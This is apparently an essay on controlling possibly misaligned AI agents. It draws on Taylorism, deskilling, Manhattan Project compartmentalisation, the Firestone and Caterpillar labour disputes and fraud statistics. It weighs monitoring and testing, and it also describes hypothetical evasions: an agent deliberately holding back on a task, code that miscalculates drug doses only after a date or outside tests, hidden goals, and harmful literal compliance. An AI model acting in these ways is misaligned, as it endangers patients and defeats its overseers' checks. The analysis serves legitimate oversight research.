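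Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, announced in December 2026 that it was shifting towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

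Some of the monitors Anthropic now runs on deployed models are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even an unreliable monitor can help a company decide what to review. Suppose it flags 2% of all acts, and a single decisive act has a 60% chance of being among them. A company that can review 10% of acts could check all the flagged ones and a random sample of the others. Its chance of catching the decisive act would rise from 10% with purely random review to about 63%. If the monitor always missed such acts, the chance would still be about 8%, only two percentage points lower than with random review.

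## Can a job be narrowed until the worker can do little harm?

Review and monitoring leave workers to decide how to do the job. An employer can also deskill the job, which means moving knowledge and most decisions from workers to managers or machines and leaving workers with narrow, prescribed tasks. This goes further than least privilege, which restricts what workers can access but not how they use it. A lathe operator with written instructions for every cut has few chances to waste time or try something different unnoticed.

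### Why managers could not detect slow work

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company as a labourer in 1878. He soon moved to a lathe and then became boss of the lathe workers. The shop paid by the piece, which should have rewarded speed. But Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, recalled that the men had agreed how fast to do each job and kept output to about a third of a good day's work, a kind of shirking Americans called "soldiering". They drove out newcomers who would not keep to the agreed pace.

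The men had a good reason to limit their output. Employers had a fixed idea of what a worker ought to earn in a day. Suppose a machinist makes 20 parts a day at 10 cents each and earns $2. If he finds a way to make 40, he earns $4 until the employer notices and cuts the pay to 5 cents a part. He then has to make twice as many parts for the same $2, and so does everyone else. Taylor admitted to friends in the shop that he would have resisted too in their place.

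Foremen could watch the men all day without detecting that they were working slowly on purpose, because they didn't know how long a job should take. Employers relied on hazy experience, casual observation, or the fastest recorded time, which the workers made sure nobody beat. Taylor timed one labourer who walked to work at three or four miles an hour and pushed a full wheelbarrow at a good pace, but walked back with it empty at about one mile an hour. His foreman could stop the men from sitting down but couldn't make them hurry.

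Taylor first tried to force his machinists to work faster. He fired or cut the pay of those who refused, lowered the price per piece, and trained inexperienced workers to replace them. The machinists responded by breaking their machines in ways that looked accidental and blaming Taylor for overstraining them. Few foremen could have withstood this, but the owners trusted Taylor's word over the machinists'. He made operators pay towards repairs, and the breakages soon stopped.

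Output rose over the next three years or so, and on many machines it doubled. Taylor still thought the gain did not justify the constant hostility. He decided the main obstacle was management's ignorance, and estimated that the workers' combined knowledge and skill was ten times his own.

### Moving the knowledge to an office

Taylor's remedy, which he called scientific management, began with an observer timing the worker's movements and comparing the methods and tools in use. Taylor thought there might be 40, 50 or 100 ways of doing the same thing in a single trade. Managers chose the quickest, turned it into rules and tables, and kept these in a planning room. Planners wrote out each worker's task at least a day ahead, with the method to use and the time allowed. Workers who did the task properly within that time earned 30 to 100% more than their ordinary wage.

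Taylor's best-known example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where about 75 men were loading pig iron onto railway cars. Each moved about 12.5 tons a day in 92-pound pieces. Taylor calculated that a first-class worker could move 47 tons and picked a man he called Schmidt to try it. A supervisor with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons, and his daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. The labour cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to 4, excluding the supervisor's wages. These figures come from Taylor, who was promoting his system.

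A time standard makes soldiering (deliberately working slowly) much easier to detect. If the planning room allows 40 minutes for a part and a machinist takes 90, he has to explain why, and managers can check his explanation against the times for the separate steps. This works well against an opportunist who wants an easier day, but a committed adversary could finish in 40 minutes and leave a crack in the part.

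### Cheaper workers or more obedient ones?

Apart from distrust, employers also had a financial reason to narrow jobs. The English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that an employer who divides up a job can buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs. In pin-making, the man who coated the pins with tin earned 72 pence a day, while a woman who fixed the heads on earned 15. Fixing heads took more than half the total working time. If the tinner had done every step himself, as fast as the specialists, the pins would still have cost more than three and a half times as much to make.

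Tinel's *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?* (2013) describes the economist Stephen Marglin's 1974 argument that employers divided work mainly to make themselves indispensable. Dividing a job saves the time workers lose switching between steps, but Marglin pointed out that they could save most of it by staying on one step for a few days, rather than all their lives. He thought merchants gave each household only one step so that nobody else could put the steps together and sell the finished product. He also mentioned a friend whose master taught him everything about making sandals except how to buy leather. The friend couldn't afford to learn this from his own mistakes, so he remained an employee.

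Landes (1986), in *What Do Bosses Really Do?*, replied that Marglin had misread history. According to Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, Landes thought that specialised producers had succeeded because they could make things more cheaply. Economists had already raised a related objection to this kind of theory, arguing that if the boss contributed nothing, workers should have been able to set up on their own.

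Berg found both accounts too simple. Merchants had great power over stocking-makers in the English East Midlands, where too many people were looking for work, but much less in the early Lancashire cotton industry, where labour was scarcer. Many workers were also in debt to the merchant who employed them. Tinel makes a similar objection to Marglin's theory. Craftsmen still knew their whole trade when merchants first divided it, so ignorance can't explain why they accepted the change. They probably had no other way to make a living. If Berg and Tinel are right, much of the power that Marglin attributed to withheld knowledge came from workers' poverty and debt, which don't affect an AI agent.

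Taylor's motive is easier to establish, since he wrote at length about wanting to end soldiering, the practice of deliberately working slowly. Braverman (1974), in *The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century*, called Taylor's central principle the "separation of conception from execution", meaning that managers work out how to do the job and workers carry it out. Braverman thought that workers who receive only general orders keep control of the work and can use that control to hold back effort, so managers had to gather the workers' knowledge, keep it to themselves, and use it to direct each step.

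But directing each step is only one kind of control. *Uncovering the Hidden History of the American Workplace* (Brecher, 1978) distinguishes it from the power to make people serve one's purposes. A nineteenth-century craftsman might decide nearly everything about how to do the work and still earn the owner a profit. Conversely, an employer may dictate a spy's every movement at a filing cabinet while the spy memorises the files.

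Sociologists also disagree about whether work became less skilled overall. Adler (2003), in *Towards Collaborative Interdependence*, quotes the son of a man who fitted the upholstery in early Cadillacs. At first the father drew the patterns, cut the cloth and sewed it. Machines and specialists took over one part of the job after another until he lost his whole trade. But such stories leave out the unskilled labourers and farmhands whose successors became machine operators, technicians and clerks.

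Adler notes that the share of American 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% in 1900 to over 80% by the end of the century. Extra schooling continued to raise pay, which suggests employers needed at least some of the additional skills. Braverman's account may be right about many crafts but wrong about the economy as a whole. A company can narrow thousands of jobs and still need more skilled people to design the machines, write the instructions and deal with problems.

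### Machines that still needed machinists

After the Second World War, engineers tried to put the instructions into the machines. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric developed record-playback for machine tools, which cut metal into shape. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. In a rival method, numerical control, a programmer converted a mathematical description of the part into commands for the cutting tool. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist for each new part, whereas with numerical control managers could give that work to programmers in an office.

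The historian David Noble argued that managers' wish to control the shop floor influenced which method succeeded. The US Air Force and MIT worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. Noble writes in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that the developers expected the software to be trivial because they did not appreciate the machinists' tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. The early machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms.

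The developers had missed that pieces of metal vary in hardness, cutting tools wear down, and programs contain mistakes. A machinist can hear that a tool is about to break and slow the machine before the tool ruins the part. If managers replace that machinist with someone who only loads metal and presses a button, the programmer has to anticipate every such problem.

Control over workers was one motive for numerical control, but the Air Force also wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that were very hard to cut by hand. In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows both doubted that numerical control generally deskilled workers. Kuttner, who ran a tool-making company, accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but said that they owned fewer than 10% of the machines. In small workshops, Kuttner saw workers becoming more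 skilled.

According to Adler, later machines with their own computers usually brought some of the programming back to the shop floor. Some companies still gave it to office staff, though production workers could easily have learned to program some of the machines. Managers at these companies feared that union rules would let untrained workers with more seniority claim the programming jobs, and they wanted to keep their freedom to choose who did the work.

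### When workers follow every instruction

Detailed instructions also give workers a way to protest. In a work-to-rule, staff come to work, follow every rule exactly and do nothing extra. In July 1968, a new union of American air traffic controllers told its members to keep aircraft the full official distance apart. Controllers had often allowed smaller gaps to cope with heavy traffic. Flights were soon badly delayed, especially around New York.

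A work-to-rule is effective because no set of instructions covers the whole job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the instructions are adequate for each step 99% of the time. If the gaps are unrelated, the worker will finish the job without meeting one only about 37% of the time. The other 63% of the time, someone has to notice the gap and use judgement. The Chinese phone factory where workers hid their faster methods from managers also depended on knowledge that its official instructions left out.

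Removing all of a worker's discretion eliminates useful initiative along with opportunities to misbehave. It also gives the worker an excuse. A machinist who sees that the written cutting speed will break the tool can follow the instructions anyway and blame the planner when it breaks.

### Telling each worker only what the job requires

Limiting what workers know can protect an employer even when the work requires judgement. One way to do this is compartmentalisation, which means telling each worker only what their task requires. General Leslie Groves made it a central rule of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

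Many of the project's workers were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where large factories separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the rest. In one factory, young women, mostly straight from high school, watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in place. They didn't know they were separating uranium. Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the site, later recalled a contest in which they produced more than the scientists who had developed the equipment. The scientists kept investigating small changes in the readings, while the operators corrected them.

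Secrecy also put Oak Ridge in danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, described the problem in a lecture years later. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers handling large tanks of uranium dissolved in water. The people in charge thought this was safe because they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and kept the amounts well below that. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, which allows much less uranium to start a chain reaction. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though the uranium would not have exploded like a bomb.

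Los Alamos sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to help. He insisted on explaining the physics to the staff because he thought they could not reliably follow safety rules they didn't understand. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant. The danger had arisen without any insider intending harm, because the people who understood neutrons and the people who handled the tanks were not allowed to compare what they knew.

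Compartmentalisation was also poor protection against Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived at Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. Fuchs worked on the calculations for the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it starts a chain reaction. The work required him to understand the design in detail, and in 1945 he described the design to Soviet intelligence.

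David Greenglass, a machinist at the same laboratory, also spied for the Soviet Union. He could provide only rough sketches of parts he had worked on and what he had picked up from colleagues. Fuchs had a much broader job and did far more damage. Los Alamos was also less compartmentalised than Groves wanted, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought the scientists would solve problems faster if they could talk to one another. Stricter rules might have reduced what Fuchs learned outside his own work, but that work required the information he most needed to pass on.

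### Narrow jobs for AI agents

An organisation can narrow an AI agent's job in much the same way. Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates drug doses. It could give one agent the whole project, or ask 20 agents to write one small function each, with its inputs and outputs specified exactly. An agent that sees only a function for converting units has little opportunity to plan a fault that harms a particular patient. Its work is also easier to test because the hospital knows what the function should produce.

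Agents are easier to keep apart than the people at Oak Ridge, who could talk over dinner. People also remember earlier parts of a secret project when they work on a new one. The hospital can instead start a fresh copy of the agent for each function, give it no record of the others, and close it when the work is done.

A narrow job doesn't make a capable model less skilled. Adler quotes an official of a shoemakers' union who complained in 1879 that machines had turned each shoemaker into "the sixty-fourth part of a shoemaker". After 40 years in such a job, the worker would know no more about making a whole shoe than on the first day. A language model that spends a month converting units still knows what it learned about medicine and computer security in training. It may guess from a variable's name that a conversion function is for drug doses. Withholding information therefore protects facts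 the model can't infer, such as a patient's name, better than it hides the purpose of the work.

The hospital could instead use a small model that lacks the skill to do much else. Babbage's cost argument supports this, because small models are cheaper to run and many steps don't need the best model. Somebody still has to divide the project and put the pieces together. If a capable AI agent does that, it will know the whole design, as Fuchs did. Much of the risk will then lie with that agent, so the hospital should concentrate its checks there.

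Dividing the project also makes some errors harder to catch. An agent that doesn't know why a function exists can't notice that the specification is wrong. One function may return a dose in milligrams while the next expects micrograms, a thousandfold difference, and both can pass their own tests. A reviewer who sees only one function will miss the error too. The hospital needs at least one reviewer who understands how the functions fit together and has time to examine the finished program.

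Exact instructions can even protect an agent that wants to cause harm from blame. Suppose the hospital tells an agent to delete the accounts of staff who haven't logged in for 90 days. The agent notices that these include a surgeon's account, unused during parental leave, and an emergency account that nobody has needed for months. A helpful agent would ask before deleting them, but a misaligned one could delete them and leave a log showing that it had done exactly what it was told. The hospital would find it very hard to tell this from an honest failure to think, so it should ask its agents to report instructions that seem wrong, and it should check whether they do.

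### When the worker knows more than the manager

Taylor's method assumed that managers could learn to understand the work better than the workers did. He claimed that the man best suited to a job was usually incapable of understanding the science behind it. The claim was insulting to machinists, but the planners in his system did have the time, records and authority to study each job. An organisation that hires an AI agent because it is better than the organisation's own staff starts with managers who understand the work less well than the agent does.

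Suppose an agent reports that a database can't run any faster. If the engineers know databases better than the agent does, they can check its reasoning and perhaps show it a faster method. If they don't, they are like the foremen at Midvale, who could see that the men were busy but not whether they were holding back. Monitoring every command the agent runs would not solve this, because the engineers would still need to know which commands would have worked better.

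The engineers could give the same task to models from different companies and use the best result as a standard, much as Taylor looked for the quickest method in the shop. If one model did its best, its result would expose any that held back. But copies of the same model might all hold back to the same extent, without the threats that Midvale's machinists used to keep one another slow. Even different models might all miss a better solution.

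Some work is much easier to check than to do, so managers can check it without matching the agent's skill. An engineer who could never have found a way to speed up a database can still time it before and after the change. Computer-checked proofs are an even better example, because a fairly simple program can confirm a proof that none of the staff could have written. These checks are least useful for work like designing a security system, where a design that seems good today may have a weakness that someone exploits a year later.

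### Overseers who lose their skill

The gap can also widen because the people who supervise AI stop practising the work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so they have to handle the most difficult situations with skills they rarely use.

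*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they still performed without AI, a relative fall of about a fifth.

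The study covered 1,443 patients but did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The result is still worrying because each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Beginners who learn with AI from the start might never acquire the skill.

Different skills may fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and read the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Someone who oversees AI agents relies mainly on this second group of skills, because the job is to understand what is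 happening and notice when it goes wrong.

Organisations can slow the loss of skill by making supervisors do some of the work themselves. A software company might have each engineer write and debug a program without AI one day a week. The company would lose up to a fifth of the time it had hoped to save, and competitors that skipped the practice would look more productive until something failed. Testing the engineers with planted faults every year would take less time. A falling score would be a sign that reviewers were losing their skill, provided the faults were as hard to find as before.

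## What did employers do when they expected sabotage from many workers at once?

Separation of duties, staff reporting and the two-person rule all depend on some workers being honest. A company that runs 2,000 copies of a misaligned model may have no honest workers among them, because the copies share whatever disposition training gave them. The nearest precedents are bitter labour disputes, in which most of a factory's workers may resent the company at the same time, and forced labour, in which people often had good reason to want the work to fail. Even these workers differed from one another more than copies of a model do.

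### Firestone's tyres

In August 2000, the tyre maker Firestone and the carmaker Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres after the tread on some of them suddenly came away from the steel belts underneath. The US road safety regulator linked the tyres it was investigating to 271 deaths. A disproportionate number of the faulty tyres came from a plant in Decatur, Illinois. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) examined whether a labour dispute there was partly to blame.

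The dispute began in early 1994, when Firestone demanded rotating 12-hour shifts and 30% lower pay for new workers. The union's contract expired in April, and its members went on strike in July. Firestone hired replacements, and by May 1995 the plant had 1,048 of them alongside 371 permanent employees. The union called off the strike that month, but the two sides did not settle until December 1996. Firestone took the strikers back only gradually, and those who returned worked next to people who had taken their colleagues' jobs.

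Krueger and Mas compared Decatur with two plants that made tyres of the same size. The one in Wilson, North Carolina, had no union. The one in Joliette, Quebec, had a six-month strike but hired no replacements (Quebec law forbids them). A code on each tyre identified the plant and week of production, so Krueger and Mas could trace 2,597 tyres that had led to compensation claims.

Four years after production, tyres made in Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as tyres from the other plants. Part of this gap may have had other causes, since Decatur's 1993 tyres already had about twice the claim rate of tyres from the other plants. After allowing for the plant, the age of the tyres and other differences, Krueger and Mas estimated that the dispute raised Decatur's claim rate to about 4.4 times its usual level. Complaints to the safety regulator followed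 a similar pattern. The extra defects probably caused about 46 deaths.

Untrained replacements were probably not the main problem, because the worst tyres did not come from the strike itself. Complaints were high for tyres made in the first half of 1994, when union members were still at work and Firestone was demanding concessions. They were fairly low for tyres made in the early months of the strike, and highest for those made from late 1995 to mid-1996, when strikers and replacements worked side by side.

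This timing is consistent with sabotage, but also with workers becoming careless because they were angry. Managers were pressing for output, and one worker testified to having pierced blisters in tyre walls with an awl, under protest. Inspectors may have let more bad tyres through. Tiredness may have contributed later, but it can't easily explain the first rise in defects, because the 12-hour shifts began only during the strike. According to Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited*, Firestone conceded that "certain manufacturing factors" at Decatur had played a part but denied that labour strife had. Krueger and Mas make a good case that the dispute damaged quality, but they do not identify anyone who ruined a tyre on purpose.

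By 2000, customers had returned about one in 400 of the tyres made in Decatur in 1995 because the tread had separated, so an inspector choosing a tyre at random would nearly always have picked a good one. Firestone tested some tyres by running them on a machine at increasing speeds until they burst. Those made in Decatur during the dispute burst sooner than those from other plants. A Decatur tyre that outlasted three quarters of that group did only about as well as a tyre in the bottom quarter from the other plants. But they all passed the test for their speed rating, which required a tyre to survive ten minutes at more than 112 miles per hour.

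The tyres had latent defects. Firestone could have noticed them by comparing how long tyres from different plants lasted, but checking only whether each tyre passed did not reveal them.

### Caterpillar's machines

A longer dispute at Caterpillar, which makes construction machines such as bulldozers, seems to have had a similar effect. It lasted from 1991 to 1998 and included two strikes, between which the union told its members to work to rule. There were many ways to build a machine with hidden faults. For example, a badly painted panel would rust early, and a bolt tightened too little would not hold its parts together properly.

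Caterpillar couldn't easily measure such faults, but people who bought the machines second-hand had years to discover them. Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, used records of 48,043 auction sales. Caterpillar made some models both in the United States and abroad, mainly in Europe and Japan, which the dispute did not reach. Mas could therefore compare American-made and foreign-made machines of the same model, built in the same year and sold in the same year.

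American machines normally sold for slightly more than foreign ones, but the price of those built during the dispute fell by about 5% relative to foreign machines. Appraisers also gave them worse reports, and they came up for auction again about 30% more often. The discount was about $4,000 on a typical machine, or more than $400 million across the roughly 100,000 machines that the dispute affected. Mas did not know which American plant had built each machine, so the American group includes some from plants without a union, which probably makes the 5% an underestimate.

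The discount lasted through most of the dispute, including long periods when union members were at work, so inexperienced replacements can't be the whole explanation. It disappeared around the time the dispute ended. The evidence of intent is better here than at Firestone because the union openly asked its members to do less, but that is evidence of shirking rather than sabotage. Nobody can tell from an auction price whether a worker left a bolt loose by accident or on purpose.

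Caterpillar may still have made money from the dispute. Mas estimated that refusing the union's terms saved about $500 million in wages during the dispute, and perhaps $1.4 billion in the long run, though this ignores customers who switched to other brands. A company can therefore profit from tolerating poor work, especially if its customers discover the faults years later and bear some of the cost. A company that replaces expensive programmers with cheap AI agents could face the same temptation.

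### Injustice and competition

Firestone and Caterpillar had both asked their workers for sacrifices that many considered unfair. Firestone made its demands just after its first profitable year under its new owner. A Caterpillar worker recalled that the company had spent the 1980s telling workers to share ideas and benefits, and then "the whole thing was jerked out from under us".

Psychologists have also linked misconduct to perceived injustice. In a 1990 study, Jerald Greenberg measured theft at factories that had temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft rose, but less where managers explained the cut fully and considerately. Maureen Ambrose and colleagues later analysed first-hand accounts of workplace sabotage and found that injustice was the most common cause. Saboteurs have a reason to present themselves as wronged, so Greenberg's measurements are the stronger evidence, though they cover theft,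 not sabotage.

Workers with no grievance may also sabotage one another if their employer makes them compete. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) hired 81 people in Chicago to raise money for a charity by phone, each for one shift. Every caller had a list that mixed recent donors with strangers, who were far less likely to give. Callers were supposed to ring everyone in order and then pass the list to the next shift. A caller could save time by skipping a stranger and marking "no answer", which left the call to a colleague. The callers did not know that the researchers would check the phone records.

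Five of the 16 callers who earned a flat $12 an hour sabotaged a colleague in this way at least once. So did ten of the 16 who earned $8 an hour, plus a further $8 if they raised more than the colleague they were paired with. With so few people, chance could explain this difference (p = 0.077). The evidence of a difference is stronger for cheating of any kind, meaning skipping strangers and lying about it, whether or not this left a colleague with more work. Half of the callers on flat pay cheated, compared with 94% of those who could earn the bonus.

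Callers rarely did anything worse, such as crossing recent donors off the list before a rival could ring them. When the researchers kept the competition but unexpectedly doubled the basic wage, 69% of callers cheated. Sabotage fell from 63% to 47%, which could again be due to chance.

An AI developer should be similarly wary of training agents by rewarding whichever one beats the others. This could teach them to hinder one another, and the developer would have no reason to assume they would stop at petty sabotage, as most of the callers did.

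### Force and careful work

Slaveholders depended on the work of people who had good reason to ruin it and who, unlike the workers at Decatur, could not resign. Slavery was a crime against them, and only the way their work was supervised should be compared with the control of AI agents.

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguished work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. An overseer can see whether someone is digging, and fear can make a person dig harder. But fear makes careful work worse, and an overseer may not know whether someone has pruned a vine properly until long afterwards. A worker with a grudge can also do lasting damage to a vine. Fenoaltea therefore expected slaveholders to use pain to get effort and rewards to get care.

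At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while free, skilled men cut it from the seam. In Maryland and Virginia, ironworks seem to have preferred incentive payments to the whip, but mines did not. The Roman farming writer Columella advised against using chain gangs and wanted overseers who could manage people without cruelty.

Fenoaltea also estimated the value of the property each enslaved worker could have damaged. On farms in the American South, it was about a quarter of the average price slaveholders put on a person. In Roman vineyards, the vines and other improvements were worth about as much as the worker's price, even after allowing for dependants. Fenoaltea's rough figures imply that Roman slaveholders in the first century BC freed people at about seven to nine times the rate of American slaveholders in the 1850s, perhaps partly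 because the promise of freedom encouraged careful work. Laws and customs also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The rewards did not replace force, since the people working for them were still enslaved.

Nazi Germany provides a harsher test. It deported nearly 8.5 million civilians to Germany for forced labour and made about 4.6 million prisoners of war work there, according to Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Groups of Forced Labourers*. Many victims of this crime died. At the peak in 1944, a third of munitions workers were foreign workers or prisoners of war, according to Custodis, quoted in Anti-Dismal (2012). Weapons need careful assembly, so Fenoaltea's theory suggests that those in charge would have turned to rewards.

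Employers improved conditions very little at the underground Mittelwerk factory, where prisoners from the Dora concentration camp assembled V-2 rockets. More than 6,000 prisoners had died or been sent to their deaths within six months, before production got under way. The death rate then fell. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) attributes this partly to the need to treat prisoners slightly better for the sake of quality. But the tunnelling had also ended, and prisoners had moved into barracks above ground. The beatings, hangings and starvation continued.

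The factory relied mainly on terror and supervision. *Slave Labor*, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, describes how the Gestapo increased its surveillance and publicly hanged prisoners for "sabotage". Engineers responsible for rocket quality were implicated in reporting supposed saboteurs to the SS, which ran the camp. The hangings are poor evidence of how much sabotage took place, because the prisoners had no fair trial.

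Engineers had also adapted the rocket's design so that prisoners could assemble it. There was about one German worker for every two prisoners, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp*, and the finished rockets stood upright for inspection beside several levels of scaffolding. Hachtmann (2010) describes assembly-line production under the Nazis as partly a "technology of domination".

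The evidence for Fenoaltea's theory is mixed. Most prisoners in Dora's network of camps did construction work, where guards could easily see effort, as the theory predicts. But the rocket factory also used force for careful work, and tried to compensate with simpler tasks, German staff and inspection. The SS also had less reason than a slaveholder to keep workers alive, because it had not bought them.

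### Choosing work that people can check

One practice worth adapting for AI agents is matching the work to what a supervisor can judge. Whether people can tell a good result from a bad one before it does harm matters much more than how hard the agent works. If they can, the work is fairly safe to delegate even when every copy of the model is misaligned.

A hospital might sort its tasks like this:

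| Task | How the hospital could check it | When a hidden fault might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the nurses' rota | A simple program confirms that every shift has enough staff. | Almost at once |
| Correcting patients' addresses | A clerk compares a sample with the original forms. | When a letter comes back |
| Writing a program that calculates drug doses | Pharmacists run it on cases where they know the answer. | With the first unusual patient |
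| Designing the security for patient records | Specialists look for weaknesses. | Years later, after a theft |

The hospital could give the first two tasks to an agent it did not trust. It would need much more testing for the third, and should leave the fourth to people or a system it has better reason to trust. Unfortunately, a very capable agent may be most useful for the work that is hardest to check.

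Even for an easy task, the check covers only what the hospital thought to look for. If the agent delivers the rota as a program, the program could contain instructions unrelated to rotas. Asking for a plain list of names and times would give the agent much less room to hide anything.

### Testing the results before use

Krueger and Mas suggested that governments could require more safety inspections of products made during a strike. A hospital could similarly test an agent's programs more thoroughly once it has reason to suspect the model. The tyre tests are a reason to keep testing programs after they pass. Pharmacists could give a dose calculator increasingly unusual cases until it failed, then see how soon calculators written by other models failed. If one model's programs consistently failed sooner, the hospital should find out why, even if every program met the official standard.

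This requires a comparison group. Krueger and Mas used the Joliette and Wilson plants, and Mas used machines built abroad. A hospital that used copies of one model for everything would have no comparison group, so it might give a different model a small share of the same work. It should also record which model wrote each program, much as the code on a tyre identified the plant and week in which it was made.

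Testing works less well against planned sabotage than against poor work. A worker who weakened a tyre at Decatur could not choose when it would burst or make it hold together during a test. An AI agent could write a program that calculated doses correctly until a certain date, or only when it detected signs of a test. The program could also harm more people than a bad tyre, which endangers those near one car, because many hospitals may install the same program.

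### Rewarding results and settling grievances

Some workers wanted money or freedom, so rewards gave them a reason to take care, but an AI agent may not want anything its employer can offer. Rewards in training work only as well as the checks that determine them, because a program with a hidden defect that passes every test earns the same reward as a sound one.

Settling the dispute was the only response that addressed the workers' reasons for doing bad work. Defects at Decatur began to decline after the December 1996 agreement, according to NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*. The quality of Caterpillar's machines also recovered. Mas thought keeping good relations with workers might have been cheaper for Caterpillar than hiring enough supervisors to watch such complicated work.

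A company can't make peace with a misaligned model in the same way, because the model's goals come from its training and not from how the company treats it. The nearest equivalent is for the developer to find and correct what went wrong in training. One advantage over settling a strike is that a successful correction reaches every copy, whereas Firestone had to win back more than a thousand people. But the union told Firestone exactly what it wanted, while a misaligned model might hide its goals, and the developer could easily correct the wrong thing.

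An employer could also wait years to find out whether the correction had worked. Tyres failed most often when they were about five years old, and Firestone announced its recall more than three years after the settlement. The settlement at Decatur did not repair the tyres already on the road. Retraining a model likewise does not repair the programs it has already written, so the hospital would have to find and retest them.

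## How are skilled insiders found, and why does it take so long?

Firestone's faulty tyres eventually came apart on the road, so people learned that something was wrong. An insider who copies files or pays invented suppliers may leave no such obvious sign, and the harm can continue until somebody notices. Research on workplace fraud gives the most detailed picture of who notices.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (2026), analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. The cases come from a survey that asked fraud examiners about the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and over $1.1 million for the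 5% that lasted more than five years.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15%, managers reviewing the accounts found 13%, automated monitoring detected 3%, and external auditors found 2%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers provided about a third.

### Safeguards and smaller losses

The ACFE asked which of 18 safeguards each employer had when the fraud took place. All 18 were associated with lower median losses, though the size of the difference varied widely.

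| Safeguard | Employers that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 |
| Active monitoring of data | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 |
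| Hotline for reports | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 and 17 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 |

These are associations, and they may mislead. A code of conduct telling staff to be honest is unlikely to halve losses by itself, and employers without one probably lack other safeguards too. Among organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 57% had a code and 24% had a hotline, compared with 95% and 85% of larger ones. Surprise audits might also uncover small frauds that other employers never notice, which would lower the median loss even if the audits had no effect on large frauds.

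The ACFE also reports that 71% of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud had been trained to recognise fraud, and concludes that trained staff were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67% of the employers in the study trained their staff, so trained employees would have supplied roughly two thirds of the tips even if training made no difference.

A more basic problem is that the study includes only detected frauds. Suppose 80 clumsy insiders and 20 skilled ones each start a fraud. Employers catch all the clumsy ones after a year, but only two of the skilled ones, after ten years. The median time to detection among the 82 known cases would be one year, and the data would omit 18 of the 20 skilled insiders.

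### Warning signs and background checks

In 84% of the cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. The most common were living beyond their means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17%). Refusing to take holidays was much rarer, but the median loss in those cases was $250,000. Separately, 45% of perpetrators had experienced a problem at work, such as a poor evaluation, a refused promotion or fear of losing their job.

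Examiners reported these signs after they knew who was guilty, and knowing that makes an expensive car look more suspicious. The study also has no figures for honest employees, many of whom have debts. Suppose a company with 10,000 staff employs ten fraudsters, and eight of them show a warning sign. If a fifth of the honest staff show one too, the company will have about 2,000 people to investigate, more than 99% of them innocent.

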